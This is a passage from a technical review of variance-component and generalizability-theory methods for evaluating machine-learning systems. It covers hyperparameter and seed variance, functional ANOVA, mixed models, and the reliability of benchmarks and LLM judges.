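
### Hand-picked levels

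All of these intervals assume that the levels are random draws from a population. Hand-picked values, such as the three values of a regularization constant in Hagmann and colleagues' work, do not meet this assumption.

In the example, changing the grid can change the component considerably, even if the model's sensitivity to the learning rate stays the same. Suppose each step from A to B to C multiplies the learning rate by ten and lowers the score by 6 points. If the developer had multiplied the learning rate by a hundred at each step, and the score had kept falling by 6 points per tenfold increase, the setting effects would have been 12, 0 and −12. The component would have risen from 34.25 to 142.25, and its share of the variance from 10.6% to 33%. Adding two intermediate learning rates to the original grid would have lowered the component to about 21, although the range stayed the same.

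Some statisticians don't regard hand-picking a factor's levels as an obstacle. Gelman quotes Frank Yates, who wrote in 1967 that it "does not affect the logical basis of the formal analysis of variance". The arithmetic is the same, but the analyst still has to say what the variance component describes, and there are two defensible answers.

The spread in scores across a chosen set of settings can be interpreted in two ways. It can describe the search the developer actually ran. If a team always tries the same three learning rates, the spread across them describes the team's practice, and no sampling is necessary. It can also describe a universe of acceptable settings that the analyst defines in advance, which is the usual approach in generalizability theory. For prompts, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires all versions to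 share the task, rubric, scoring method and answer format. That makes the universe fairly clear, though the prompts still have to represent it. A universe of "reasonable learning rates" is much vaguer, and two laboratories could easily disagree about its limits by a factor of ten.

### Fixed effects with a finite-population variance

The dispute is partly about what "fixed" and "random" effects are. Gelman lists five definitions from the statistical literature and shows that they conflict. An effect is fixed under one definition if the analyst is interested in those particular levels, under another if the levels exhaust the population, and under a third if the analyst estimates it without shrinkage. Three learning rates that a company has settled on are fixed under the first two definitions, but random under the third if the analyst fits them with `(1 | setting)`.

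Gelman's solution is to fit the same model either way and then choose between two variances. The *superpopulation* variance, σ²_r, describes the population from which new levels would come. The *finite-population* variance describes the spread of the levels in the study:

s²_r = Σ(effect − mean effect)² / (k − 1)

where k is the number of levels and the effects are the true ones, free of residual noise. Both have the same estimate here, 34.25, but very different precision:

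| | Four sentences | A thousand sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-population variance | 17 to 60 | 33 to 36 |
| Superpopulation variance | 8 to 1,420 | 9 to 1,350 |

More sentences make the estimate of the finite-population variance more precise, because they reduce the error in the estimated effects of the three learning rates. This variance is usually the better choice for hand-picked hyperparameters, since it describes only the rates that were tried, but its value depends on which rates are in the grid.

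The appropriate variance can differ between factors in the same study. Gelman analyzes how long internet messages took to travel from 45 places to four destinations through two companies, hour by hour, in two weeks. He considers the finite-population variance sensible for comparing the two companies and the 25 hours. But the places and weeks come from a larger population, so generalizing to other places and weeks requires the superpopulation variance.

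Zaslavsky, in a *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, replies that a finite-population variance is rarely of interest because researchers usually want a more general law. Even the 50 US states, though a complete set, are often treated as a sample from a larger hypothetical population. Hox and Hoijtink, in another comment on the paper, would usually rather know the treatment effects or the differences between them. Gelman agrees that a variance can't replace these. For example, a developer choosing between learning rates A and B needs to know that A scores 6 points higher. The variance component is useful for comparing sources of variation.

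### What authors chose in 2026

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error* treats items and prompts as random and the judging models as fixed. He argues that researchers choose judges deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. He also treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to the dose of a drug.

However, his confidence intervals include a term for the variance between models, to allow for new judges. When the target was the average over a fixed panel of judges, the intervals contained that average 99–100% of the time instead of 95%. For such a target, he recommends holding the judges and prompts fixed and resampling only the items. Treating a factor as fixed in the regression formula is therefore not enough, because the interval must also treat it as the claim requires.

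Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, instead treat both models and prompts as random, because they draw conclusions about language models in general. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and measured how far the ratings were from the pupils' actual learning gains. With 16 independent draws, the interval for a component runs from about half to 2.4 times the estimate. That is tolerable, but models that share training data or a developer may amount to fewer than 16 independent draws.

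Each choice fits its paper's question. Messing's is also safer for a panel of three judges, which is too few to estimate the population variance well. But he treats prompts as random with only four or five versions, so the same objection applies to them.

### How many interactions to include

The analyst must also decide which interactions to include in the model. Omitting the interaction between items and settings inflates the residual, as in the rating tutorial, but can have little effect on the estimates of the main components. Suppose the developer runs each of the twelve combinations ten times, and the true components are 281 for items, 34.25 for settings, 6 for the interaction and 2 for noise. Without the interaction term, the estimates would average about 283 for items, 35.7 for settings and 5.2 for the residual.

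The simpler model does more damage to comparisons between settings. The difference between learning rates A and B should have a standard error of 1.76, because it depends on how four particular sentences respond to the change. The simpler model gives 0.51, because it treats ten runs of one sentence as nearly as informative as ten sentences. The estimated difference is the same in both models. Matuschek and colleagues (2015) likewise found in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that, in balanced designs, the choice of random effects can change the standard errors but not the estimated fixed effects.

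Experimental psychologists have argued about this problem for years, with participants and stimuli in place of items. In 2013 Barr and colleagues advised them to "keep it maximal" and include every random effect the design allows, including all random slopes and correlations. Omitting a slope that varies produces too many false positives, as in the example. But Matuschek and colleagues showed that a maximal model can also reduce statistical power, so real effects go undetected.

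The maximal model can also be too large for the data. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) counts 90 parameters for an experiment with three factors, and reports that the fit often fails to converge even for small models. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that such failures usually come from fitting a model too complex for the data, not from a poor algorithm. Switching to a Bayesian analysis with weak priors doesn't help, and a model that does converge may still be impossible to interpret. They recommend simplifying the model until the data can support it.

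Evaluations of machine-learning systems can avoid much of this argument. A term such as `(1 | item:setting)` adds a single variance, however many settings there are, whereas the maximal version adds a separate variance for each setting and a correlation for each pair. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, compares both approaches on 890 published results about how well language models agree with human graders on schoolchildren's short answers. Lower values of AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters, indicate a better model:

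| Random effects | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, studies, models, training methods | 14 | −680.5 | −613.4 |
| The same, with all two-way interactions | 20 | −939.6 | −843.8 |
| The same, with some three-way interactions | 23 | −934.0 | −823.8 |
| Correlated effects for every item | 175 | −797.9 | 40.6 |

Adding six interaction variances greatly improved the statistical model, but the maximal version was worse by both criteria. A model that was too simple could also mislead. Larger language models appeared to agree less with human graders when the only random effects were for items and for each combination of study, model and training method, but they appeared to agree more once the two-way interactions were included.

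Hardy nevertheless relies on the maximal model, because he wants to know how much each item's results vary between studies and systems. To avoid estimates on the boundary, he fits it again with Bayesian methods. With 175 parameters and 890 results, whether he found a disadvantage for GPT-style models depended on the estimation method. The likelihood fit put the disadvantage at 0.14, with an interval that included zero, while the Bayesian fit put it at 0.37, with an interval that excluded zero.

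## How much hyperparameters and seeds contribute

The summarization method BART+R3F beat its baseline with its best configuration but did worse than the baseline on average, mostly because of one hyperparameter. The method is meant to keep fine-tuning from erasing what a language model learned earlier. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input text and penalizes the model if its output changes much. A regularization constant, λ, sets the weight of this penalty. The method's developers gave three possible values for λ (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two kinds of noise, and reported the best results from ten unknown seeds.

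Hagmann and colleagues trained all six combinations with five new seeds each, 30 versions in total, and scored every summary separately. These are the shares of the variance for Rouge-1 and two related measures, Rouge-2 (shared word pairs) and Rouge-L (the longest shared sequence of words):

| Source | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles (items) | 55.8% | 62.7% | 47.9% |
| Regularization constant λ | 15.0% | 8.3% | 28.4% |
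| Random seed | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Type of noise | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Residual | 27.1% | 28.3% | 23.4% |

The Rouge-1 column adds up to only 98.9%. The published variances give 28.0% for the residual, so the 27.1% is probably a slip.

For Rouge-1, the λ component corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Much of this probably comes from λ = 0.1, which did worse than the smaller values on Rouge-2. If the two smaller values did equally well, a component of this size means that λ = 0.1 scored almost 9 points lower, about 35 compared with 44. The smaller values would then roughly match the baseline's 44.15. The same calculation for Rouge-2 and Rouge-L also puts the smaller values just below the baseline. So the method seems to have performed about as well as the baseline with two of its three published values and much worse with the third, although its purpose was to make fine-tuning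 more stable.

Hagmann and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to compare a model with one shared mean for the two systems against a model with separate means. The test gave p < 0.0001 both for the best versions and for the whole grid. Both models include a random effect for each article, so differences between easy and hard articles don't count as noise.

The second p-value applies only to these 30 versions, because the models written out in the paper have no random effect for λ. Thousands of scores under λ = 0.1 are low for the same reason, but the test counts them as separate evidence. If we treat the three values of λ as draws from a population, the grid average has a standard error of about 2.9 points (5.0/√3), almost as large as the method's deficit of 3.1 points. The experiment shows that a bad λ substantially lowers scores, but not how the method would do on average with other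 values.

### Small shares and large differences

The seed can matter when comparing systems even though it accounts for only 0.7% of the variance among individual summaries. Most of that variance comes from the articles, and it largely cancels when developers average over a large test set or compare two systems on the same articles. The seed's effect remains, because a trained model has only one seed. The seed effect has a standard deviation of 1.1 Rouge-1 points, about twice the best version's 0.57-point lead over the best baseline.

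That figure is rough because it comes from five seeds and the model has no term for the interaction between seed and λ, so the seed component may include some of that interaction. The baseline varied much less, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points across 18 seeds.

Hagmann and colleagues also tested whether the effect of λ depended on an article's readability, a score based on the lengths of sentences and words. With λ = 0.1, Rouge-2 fell as articles became easier to read. But the best version of BART+R3F gained most over the best baseline on easy articles, so the choice of λ matters most there. In a similar analysis of word rarity, scores with λ = 0.1 fell as words became rarer, while the best version had its advantage on articles with common words. The kinds of articles where the method helped most made up less than a quarter of the data.

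The λ component also depends on the data set. On a second data set, of Reddit posts, the original developers had reported a rise in Rouge-1 from 24.19 to 30.31, but they hadn't published how they split the posts into training and test data. With another split, Hagmann and colleagues found a significant improvement only on Rouge-2, and it was small. The hyperparameters contributed almost no variance on this data set.

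### The grid of 12,150 networks

Riezler and Hagmann fitted a mixed model to the mean accuracies of the 12,150 versions of their liver-score network. The model had a random effect for each of seven hyperparameters, including the seed, and no interactions.

| Source | Values tried | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3, 5, 7 | 31.0% |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 6.2% |
| Batch size | six, from 1 to 64 | 1.0% |
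| Maximum layer width | five, from 16 to 256 | 0.5% |
| Dropout | five, from 0 to 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Random seed | three | 0.008% |
| Residual | | 61.2% |

The seventh hyperparameter, the number of passes through the training data, is in the paper's model but missing from its results. The other shares add up to 100%, so this hyperparameter's variance component may have been zero.

The table has no row for items because each network's score is an average over the same measurement points. The 31.0% for layers is therefore a share of the variance among networks and can't be compared with the 15.0% for λ in the summarization study. Without the articles and the residual, λ would account for 94% of the variance in the summarization table.

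The smaller grid of 27 networks, with a separate prediction for each measurement point, gives very different figures. In a version without the blood value that defines the liver score, the measurement points accounted for 70.5% of the variance, the learning rate for 0.39%, the seed for 0.30% and the number of layers for 0.05%. Including the points makes every other share smaller but can't explain why layers now rank below seeds. The outcome also differs, since the analysis used the networks' accuracy in the large grid and their predictions in the small one. Two equally accurate networks can make different predictions for the same patient.

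The 61.2% residual in the large grid must consist mostly of interactions, because averaging removed the differences in difficulty between measurement points and there is only one network for each combination of hyperparameters and seed. For example, a deep network may need a lower learning rate than a shallow one, or a particular seed may work well only with some architectures.

The grid was large enough to estimate interactions between pairs of factors. The seven factors form 21 pairs, whose interactions would use only 184 of the 12,149 degrees of freedom. Without these terms, we know only that the separate effects explain less than two fifths of the variance. Riezler and Hagmann advise freezing hyperparameters with small components and concentrating on the others, but a learning rate with a share of 6.2% might still largely determine the scores of networks with seven layers.

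### Functional ANOVA

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) had already described a way to estimate such interactions without a full grid. The method trains a *surrogate model* on the configurations that an automatic tuning program happened to try. This model predicts the score of any configuration, including untried ones. *Functional ANOVA* then splits the variance of the predictions over the whole hyperparameter space.

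For two hyperparameters x and y, the surrogate's prediction ŷ(x, y) splits into four parts:

ŷ(x, y) = f₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

Here f₀ is the average prediction over the whole space. To find f₁(x), we hold x at one value, average the predictions over all values of y and subtract f₀. We find f₂(y) the same way, and the interaction f₁₂ is what remains of the prediction after subtracting f₀, f₁ and f₂. The variance of each of these three functions is the average of its square, and its share is that variance divided by the total variance. With continuous hyperparameters, the averages are integrals.

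These integrals would be slow to compute for an arbitrary surrogate, so Hutter and colleagues use a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree divides the hyperparameter space into boxes and predicts one score for each. An integral is then a sum of these scores weighted by box size, and the time to compute it grows only linearly with the number of boxes.

If the four rows of the example table were dropout rates instead of sentences, and the random-forest surrogate reproduced all twelve scores, functional ANOVA would give 88.5% for dropout, 10.0% for the learning rate and 1.5% for their interaction. These are the shares of the sum of squares from the classical ANOVA. Functional ANOVA doesn't subtract a residual, because it treats the surrogate as an exact description of how hyperparameters affect the score. Any noise the surrogate has fitted therefore counts as an effect.

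Hutter and colleagues checked the method on an algorithm that finds topics in a collection of documents by processing them in batches. They had scores for a full grid of 288 configurations but trained the forest on only 100. Batch size accounted for 65% of the variance in how well the algorithm predicted text, and the interaction between batch size and the rate at which the algorithm forgets old batches accounted for another 18%. The forgetting rate mattered much more with small batches. The predicted averages closely matched those from the full grid. For running time, the forgetting rate accounted for 54% of the variance and batch size for 21%.

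The method also works in spaces far too large for a grid, such as the 768 hyperparameters of Auto-WEKA, a program that chooses and tunes a learning algorithm. On five data sets, the choice of algorithm explained the most variance, 31% to 58%. That result is plausible, but for one of the data sets each forest was trained on only about 99 configurations, so there is little reason to trust the smaller shares.

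A large share of the variance can also come from hyperparameter values that no sensible user would choose. Hutter and colleagues checked for this by treating every configuration worse than the default as equal to the default. For one set of problems given to CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, the share of variance from separate hyperparameter effects fell from 55% to 5%. Most of the original variance had come from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults. The λ component in the summarization study probably arose the same way, since it seems to reflect mainly how badly one value performed.

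### What each method can answer

For tuning, functional ANOVA has clear advantages over a mixed model. It estimates scores at values between those tried, and it can estimate interactions from an irregular set of configurations. It also produces a curve of the average score across each hyperparameter's values, whereas a variance component for learning rates doesn't show which rate is best. In lecture slides, Riezler and Hagmann describe functional ANOVA as less flexible than a mixed model, which is true of the data it can represent.

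*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) objects that functional ANOVA doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. This is true of the percentages, but the curves often show the direction. A more serious limit is that each analysis covers one tuning run on one data set. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) points this out and extends the method to many data sets. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) adapts functional ANOVA to hierarchical spaces, where some hyperparameters exist only if another has a certain value.

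A mixed model is the better choice for questions about test items and repeated runs. Functional ANOVA, as Hutter and colleagues use it, averages scores over test problems before training the surrogate. It therefore has no item component and can't show whether a hyperparameter affects easy and hard items differently, an interaction they named as future work. A mixed model can estimate this interaction and, given replicates, separate real effects from noise. It also describes the population that new items or seeds will come from, whereas functional ANOVA describes a fixed hyperparameter space and by default weights every value equally.

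A developer could combine the two methods by using functional ANOVA to find the important hyperparameters, then scoring a small grid of their settings item by item and fitting a mixed model to those scores.

### What search-engine researchers had already done

Information retrieval researchers, who evaluate search engines, had combined items with system components well before the summarization study. In *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, Ferro and Silvello (2016) built 400 search engines by combining five options for *stop lists* (common words to ignore), five for *stemmers* (rules that reduce words to their stems) and 16 ranking formulas. They ran each engine on the same 50 search topics, and treated topics as random effects and components as fixed effects.

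For one collection, the sums of squares were 820.99 for topics, 36.44 for systems and 88.20 for the residual. Converting them with expected mean squares gives variance shares of 87.0%, 3.6% and 9.4%. Ferro and Silvello report an effect size of 0.28 for systems, which they classify as large. Both figures for systems are correct, because the effect size leaves out the differences between topics, and 3.6 is 28% of the remaining 13.0.

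They then split the variation between systems into its parts:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share of system variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop list × ranking formula | 17.01 | 47% |
| Stop list | 9.89 | 27% |
| Ranking formula | 5.16 | 14% |
| Stemmer | 4.16 | 11% |
| Other interactions | 0.21 | 1% |

Nearly half of the variation between systems came from one interaction. A model with only separate effects, like the one for the liver networks, would have left that variation in the residual. The separate effect of the stop list came mainly from using any list rather than none, since the four lists differed little in their effect.

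Hagmann and colleagues write that such studies "ignore an incorporation of data variability into their analysis". This is wrong for Ferro and Silvello, whose model includes topics, which account for most of the variance. Riezler and Hagmann's own book had correctly described the retrieval studies as treating search queries as random effects. A fair but narrower criticism would be that Ferro and Silvello had only one score for each topic and system, so they couldn't separate the topic-system interaction from noise, and that they didn't relate this interaction to properties of the topics, as the summarization study did with readability.

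Robertson and Kanoulas (2012) had also studied that interaction in *On per-topic variance in IR evaluation*, where they resampled the documents to create replicates for each topic and system. They found that some topics had much noisier scores than others, which a single residual variance can't represent. Hagmann and colleagues credit them with the idea of treating test data as random effects.

*Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, Samarov and Soboroff, 2017) uses random shards of the document collection as replicates. In a talk on this work, Voorhees reports that including the interaction halved the average width of the confidence intervals for 40 systems, from 0.064 to 0.032. With this method, 741 of the 780 pairs of systems differed significantly, compared with 409 with a t-test.

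These results probably overstate how well the evaluation would distinguish systems on new topics. The intervals come from reshuffling the residuals while keeping the same 50 topics, so unlike a t-test across topics, they don't include the uncertainty from drawing other topics. There is also some doubt about the intervals' widths, because *System Effect Estimation by Sharding* reproduced the number of significant pairs but produced intervals only about half as wide as the published ones.

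### Seed variance in current training

The seed shares of 0.7% and 0.008% also need a second look, because both studies treated the seed as a crossed factor. Its component then measures whether a particular seed gives better or worse scores across all configurations. There is little reason to expect this, because the same seed produces different starting weights for a three-layer network and a seven-layer one. Suppose a developer trains two configurations with three seeds each:

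| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 82 |
| Configuration 2 | 74 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Mean | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

All three seeds average 77, so a crossed analysis shows no seed effect. But retraining either configuration with a new seed changes its score with a standard deviation of 2 points. To estimate this variation, the analyst has to nest seeds within configurations. The liver grid has 4,050 configurations with three seeds each, enough for a very precise estimate. The published analysis does not separate this variation from the rest of the 61.2% residual.

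Recent experiments measure the seed's contribution directly by changing only the seed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds. Substantial variation remained when the order of the training data was fixed and only the starting weights differed. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which comes from having a limited number of test questions. If the two variances add, the correct standard error is about 1.7 times the one evaluators usually quote.

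It is tempting to divide seed variance further, into one part for the starting weights and one for the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives the figures for a model with 300 million parameters, from five training runs under each condition:

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 | 6.7 |
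| Starting weights only | 0.0076 | 5.8 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 5.2 |

The variances from the two single sources add up to 11.0, much more than the 6.7 from varying both together. An interaction could explain this. Changing either source alone also changes the combination, so each single-source variance includes the whole interaction, and adding them counts it twice. Solving the equations gives 23% for starting weights, 14% for data order and 63% for the interaction. With five runs per condition, these percentages are very uncertain, and the true variances might even be additive. But they fit the paper's explanation that a small amount of instability is enough to produce most of the variance. On that view, any change to the seed is effectively a new draw, so it makes little sense to attribute the variance to one source or the other.

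A crossed experiment can test this more directly. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, combines each of ten sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. Starting weights have an effect of their own if the same sets score well across the pairings, but if their ranking keeps changing, the interaction between weights and pairings dominates.

Seed variance is easier to break down when training has separate stages. *GSLM2* (2026) examines a system in which an encoder turns speech into discrete units and a language model then learns from them. The encoder's training accounted for 67% to 98% of the seed variance, depending on the benchmark. At 98%, a developer who retrained only the language model would see about a seventh of the true standard deviation. Repeating the language model's training with the same seed produced less than a tenth of the variance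 that different seeds did, so hardware randomness contributed little. The split between encoder and language model assumes that the two don't interact, and the pretraining figures above are a reason to check this.

These experiments all hold the hyperparameters fixed, so they can't show whether seeds matter more or less than learning rates in current models. Comparing the two would require training every configuration with several seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers even seed variance alone too compute-intensive to measure for large language models, and instead uses the variation among the last few checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run. This takes almost no extra compute, but the checkpoints share the same starting weights and much of the same training history, so the variation among them can't show whether one run is consistently better than another.

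## From components to reliability and to the design of an evaluation

Variance components describe single scores, but developers usually act on averages, such as a learning rate's average score over the test set. Generalizability theory uses the components to estimate how reliable such an average is. The analyst first chooses the *object of measurement*, the thing the scores are meant to tell apart. Its variance counts as signal. Other variance counts as error if it could lead to a wrong conclusion, so the amount of error depends on which conclusion the analyst wants to draw.

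Suppose the developer in the example wants to find the sentences that are hardest to translate. For a ranking, the learning rate does no harm, because it raises or lowers all the sentences by the same amount, and only the residual can put two sentences in the wrong order. But if the developer wants to know whether a sentence would average at least 70 across learning rates, a score from an unusually good learning rate is misleading too. The *relative* error variance therefore contains only the residual, while the *absolute* error variance also contains the setting component. Averaging over n settings divides both by n:

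relative coefficient = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_res/n)

absolute coefficient = σ²_s / (σ²_s + (σ²_r + σ²_res)/n)

Both coefficients are 1 when there is no error and approach 0 as error grows large relative to the signal. Brennan (2025) calls them the generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992.

A developer who wants to choose a learning rate needs the opposite arrangement, with learning rates as the object and sentences as a source of error. The same three components (281 for items, 34.25 for settings and 7 for the residual) then give very different results:

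| Object of measurement | Averaged over | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | one learning rate | 0.976 | 0.872 |
| Sentences | three learning rates | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| Learning rates | one sentence | 0.830 | 0.106 |
| Learning rates | four sentences | 0.951 | 0.322 |

The relative coefficient is roughly the squared correlation between the observed averages and the ones that unlimited data would give. Its value of 0.951 means the developer can be fairly confident that the ranking of the learning rates would hold on other sentences. The mixed model multiplied setting A's observed effect by the same 0.951, which shrank it from 6 points to 5.7. The absolute coefficient is only 0.322 because an average over four sentences depends heavily on which four the developer drew. Setting A probably beats setting B, but its score on new sentences could differ considerably from 66. Raising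 the absolute coefficient to 0.8 would take 34 sentences.

Hagmann and colleagues use an absolute coefficient, φ, with sentences as the object, but their formula leaves out the divisors. For the example it gives 0.872 however many learning rates the developer tries. The earlier book by Riezler and Hagmann includes the divisors in its definition, so the same data could give 0.953, although the book's own figures for trained models leave them out. The undivided version is appropriate for someone who will use a single trained model, but anyone who plans to average over learning rates needs the divisors.

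Without them, φ is the items' share of the variance. Hagmann and colleagues cite a scale by Koo and Li on which values below 50% are poor, 50–75% moderate, 75–90% good and above 90% excellent. They also mention a simpler threshold of 80%. On the Koo and Li scale, their summarization study had moderate reliability for Rouge-1 and Rouge-2 and poor reliability for Rouge-L.

### Items or systems as the object

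Riezler and Hagmann make items the object of measurement because they want to know whether a model would perform similarly if retrained. If scores differ mainly because the sentences differ, another choice of seed or learning rate would have given much the same results. They recommend publishing φ next to the best score, so that readers can see how much a high score may depend on extensive tuning. A reader might then prefer a system that scores slightly lower but is less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

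*Ask Which, Not How Good* treats systems as the object of measurement, because people use benchmarks to decide which system is better. A question that is hard for every system adds to the item variance but doesn't help with that decision. On two of the benchmarks in the study, differences between systems made up less than 5% of the variance in the scores. An analysis with items as the object would count the much larger differences between questions as signal, so such a benchmark could appear reliable even though it hardly separates the systems.

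For comparing systems, the second choice is clearly right. The first suits questions about robustness, but φ also rises when the test set contains a wider mix of easy and hard items. Removing the hardest sentence from the example lowers φ from 0.872 to 0.764, below the 80% threshold, although the model and the learning rates are the same. Riezler and Hagmann acknowledge that their method needs varied test data, which they expect in medicine, where patients range from healthy to very ill. But two models tested on different data can't be compared by φ alone. The setting component measures more directly how much the learning rate matters. In the example, it corresponds to a typical shift of about 6 points.

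*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the same weakness with a language model as judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers, each against a list of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A standard reliability coefficient, with answers as the object of measurement and the ten points as the source of error, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have received almost the same coefficient. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

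When systems are the object of measurement, the reliability coefficient depends on which systems are included. *EveTAR* (2017), a collection of Arabic tweets for testing search engines, therefore presents its coefficients as the reliability of one particular ranking, not the quality of the collection. Many published comparisons involve systems of similar strength, which are harder to distinguish. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted its analysis to ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%.

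### Predicting designs that nobody has run

We can use the divisors to predict an evaluation's reliability before running it. Brennan's example is a writing test in which several raters mark each essay. A first study estimates the components for single marks: 0.25 for candidates, 0.06 for essay topics, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for candidates × topics, 0.04 for candidates × raters, 0 for topics × raters and 0.12 for the residual. The planned test has three topics and two raters. We divide components that involve topics by 3, those that involve raters by 2, and those that involve both, including the residual, by 6. The relative error is then 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the relative coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. The absolute error also includes 0.06/3 + 0.02/2, which lowers the coefficient to 0.68.

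Extra topics help more than extra raters in this example, because candidates who write well on one topic often do worse on another, while raters mostly agree on who writes well. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the most important empirical result of generalizability theory for tests of practical performance is that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

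The older Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For sentences scored under three learning rates instead of one, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.953, up from 0.872, which matches the earlier result. The formula works here because averaging over learning rates reduces all of the error. In a design with topics and raters, it would overestimate the benefit of adding raters, since more raters don't reduce the error from the topics a candidate happens to get.

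Riezler and Hagmann used such projections to plan the annotation of translations. In their experiment with ten raters, scores from one rater annotating once had a reliability of 12% for marking errors and 60% for correcting them. Two raters annotating twice each would reach about 80% for corrections. For markings, they recommend 10 to 12 raters with three to five repetitions. The published components support these recommendations only under the relative coefficient. The absolute coefficient, which they say they use, would be 78% for markings even with 12 raters and five repetitions. With either coefficient, the projections are rough because the sentence component was estimated from only five sentences.

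*How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies the method to language models that rate learners' responses. Its data are simulated, so its numbers illustrate the calculation and can't show how real models behave. With s for the response, q for the prompt, m for the model and e for variation between runs, the relative error variance is

σ²_sq/n_q + σ²_sm/n_m + σ²_sqm/(n_q n_m) + σ²_e/(n_q n_m n_r)

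where n_q, n_m and n_r are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. The absolute error adds σ²_q/n_q + σ²_m/n_m + σ²_qm/(n_q n_m). *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives these projections:

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per response | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
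| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five runs of one prompt and model require more model calls than one run each of two prompts with two models, and yield much lower reliability. Repeated runs reduce only the last term of the error, so even unlimited runs would raise the reliability of a single prompt and model only to 0.80. Yet researchers usually check agreement between repeated runs. In the simulated data, the median Krippendorff's alpha between runs, a common measure of agreement, was 0.93. This figure is high because a model that scores a particular response higher or lower than other models do will do so in every run, which counts as agreement.

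The uncertainty of the components carries over to these projections. Randomly deleting 3% of the ratings, as the tutorial did, would change the coefficients for a single rating by only about 0.003 at most. Having only three models matters much more. Putting the two limits of the interval for the model component (0.020 and 4.136) into the formula gives an absolute coefficient for a single rating of 0.70 to 0.19. The relative coefficient leaves out this component and depends on the interactions, which have much narrower intervals, such as 0.126 to 0.191 for responses × models. But even these intervals are based on the assumption that other models would disagree about as much as the three in the study.

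A researcher who will only ever use these three models can treat them as fixed. The quantity being measured is then the three models' average rating of each response, and the relative coefficient for four prompts, three models and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The ratings themselves are unchanged, and the higher coefficient applies only to this panel of models.

Two studies let us check such projections against real data. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tests the formula's prediction that averaging the scores of k judges divides the variance of the interaction between systems and judges by k. The author averaged scores within random groups of two or three judges and estimated the interaction variance again. The new estimates were between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted values, with a median ratio of 1.01.

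The other study treats trained models as the source of error. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, combined six text encoders, which turn an essay into numbers, with four methods for turning those numbers into a mark. Each of the 24 resulting configurations marked two essays from each of 300 candidates in an English exam. With candidates as the object of measurement, the relative coefficient was 0.773 and the absolute coefficient was 0.763. No configuration was much stricter than the others overall, but their marks for individual candidates differed considerably. Based on the published components, the coefficient for a single configuration marking both essays would be only about 0.43.

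Gui compares the projections with the results for smaller grids within the data, such as two encoders with three marking methods. The projections can differ from these results because they treat the configurations as interchangeable draws from a large population. A projection may require five marking methods when only four exist, or assume more variety than the available configurations have. Reliability can also differ between essays, which a single coefficient does not show. When Gui made the essay the object of measurement and divided the essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was, the absolute coefficient fell from 0.876 in the most predictable group to 0.838 in the least predictable one.

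### The ceiling for a single judge

*Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the same calculation to benchmarks with language models as judges. It uses 350,000 judgments of answers to questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a new set of questions that the author had selected because systems differed on them. The judges gave each answer a score from 0 to 5. With s now standing for the system, i for the item and j for the judge, the relative error variance is

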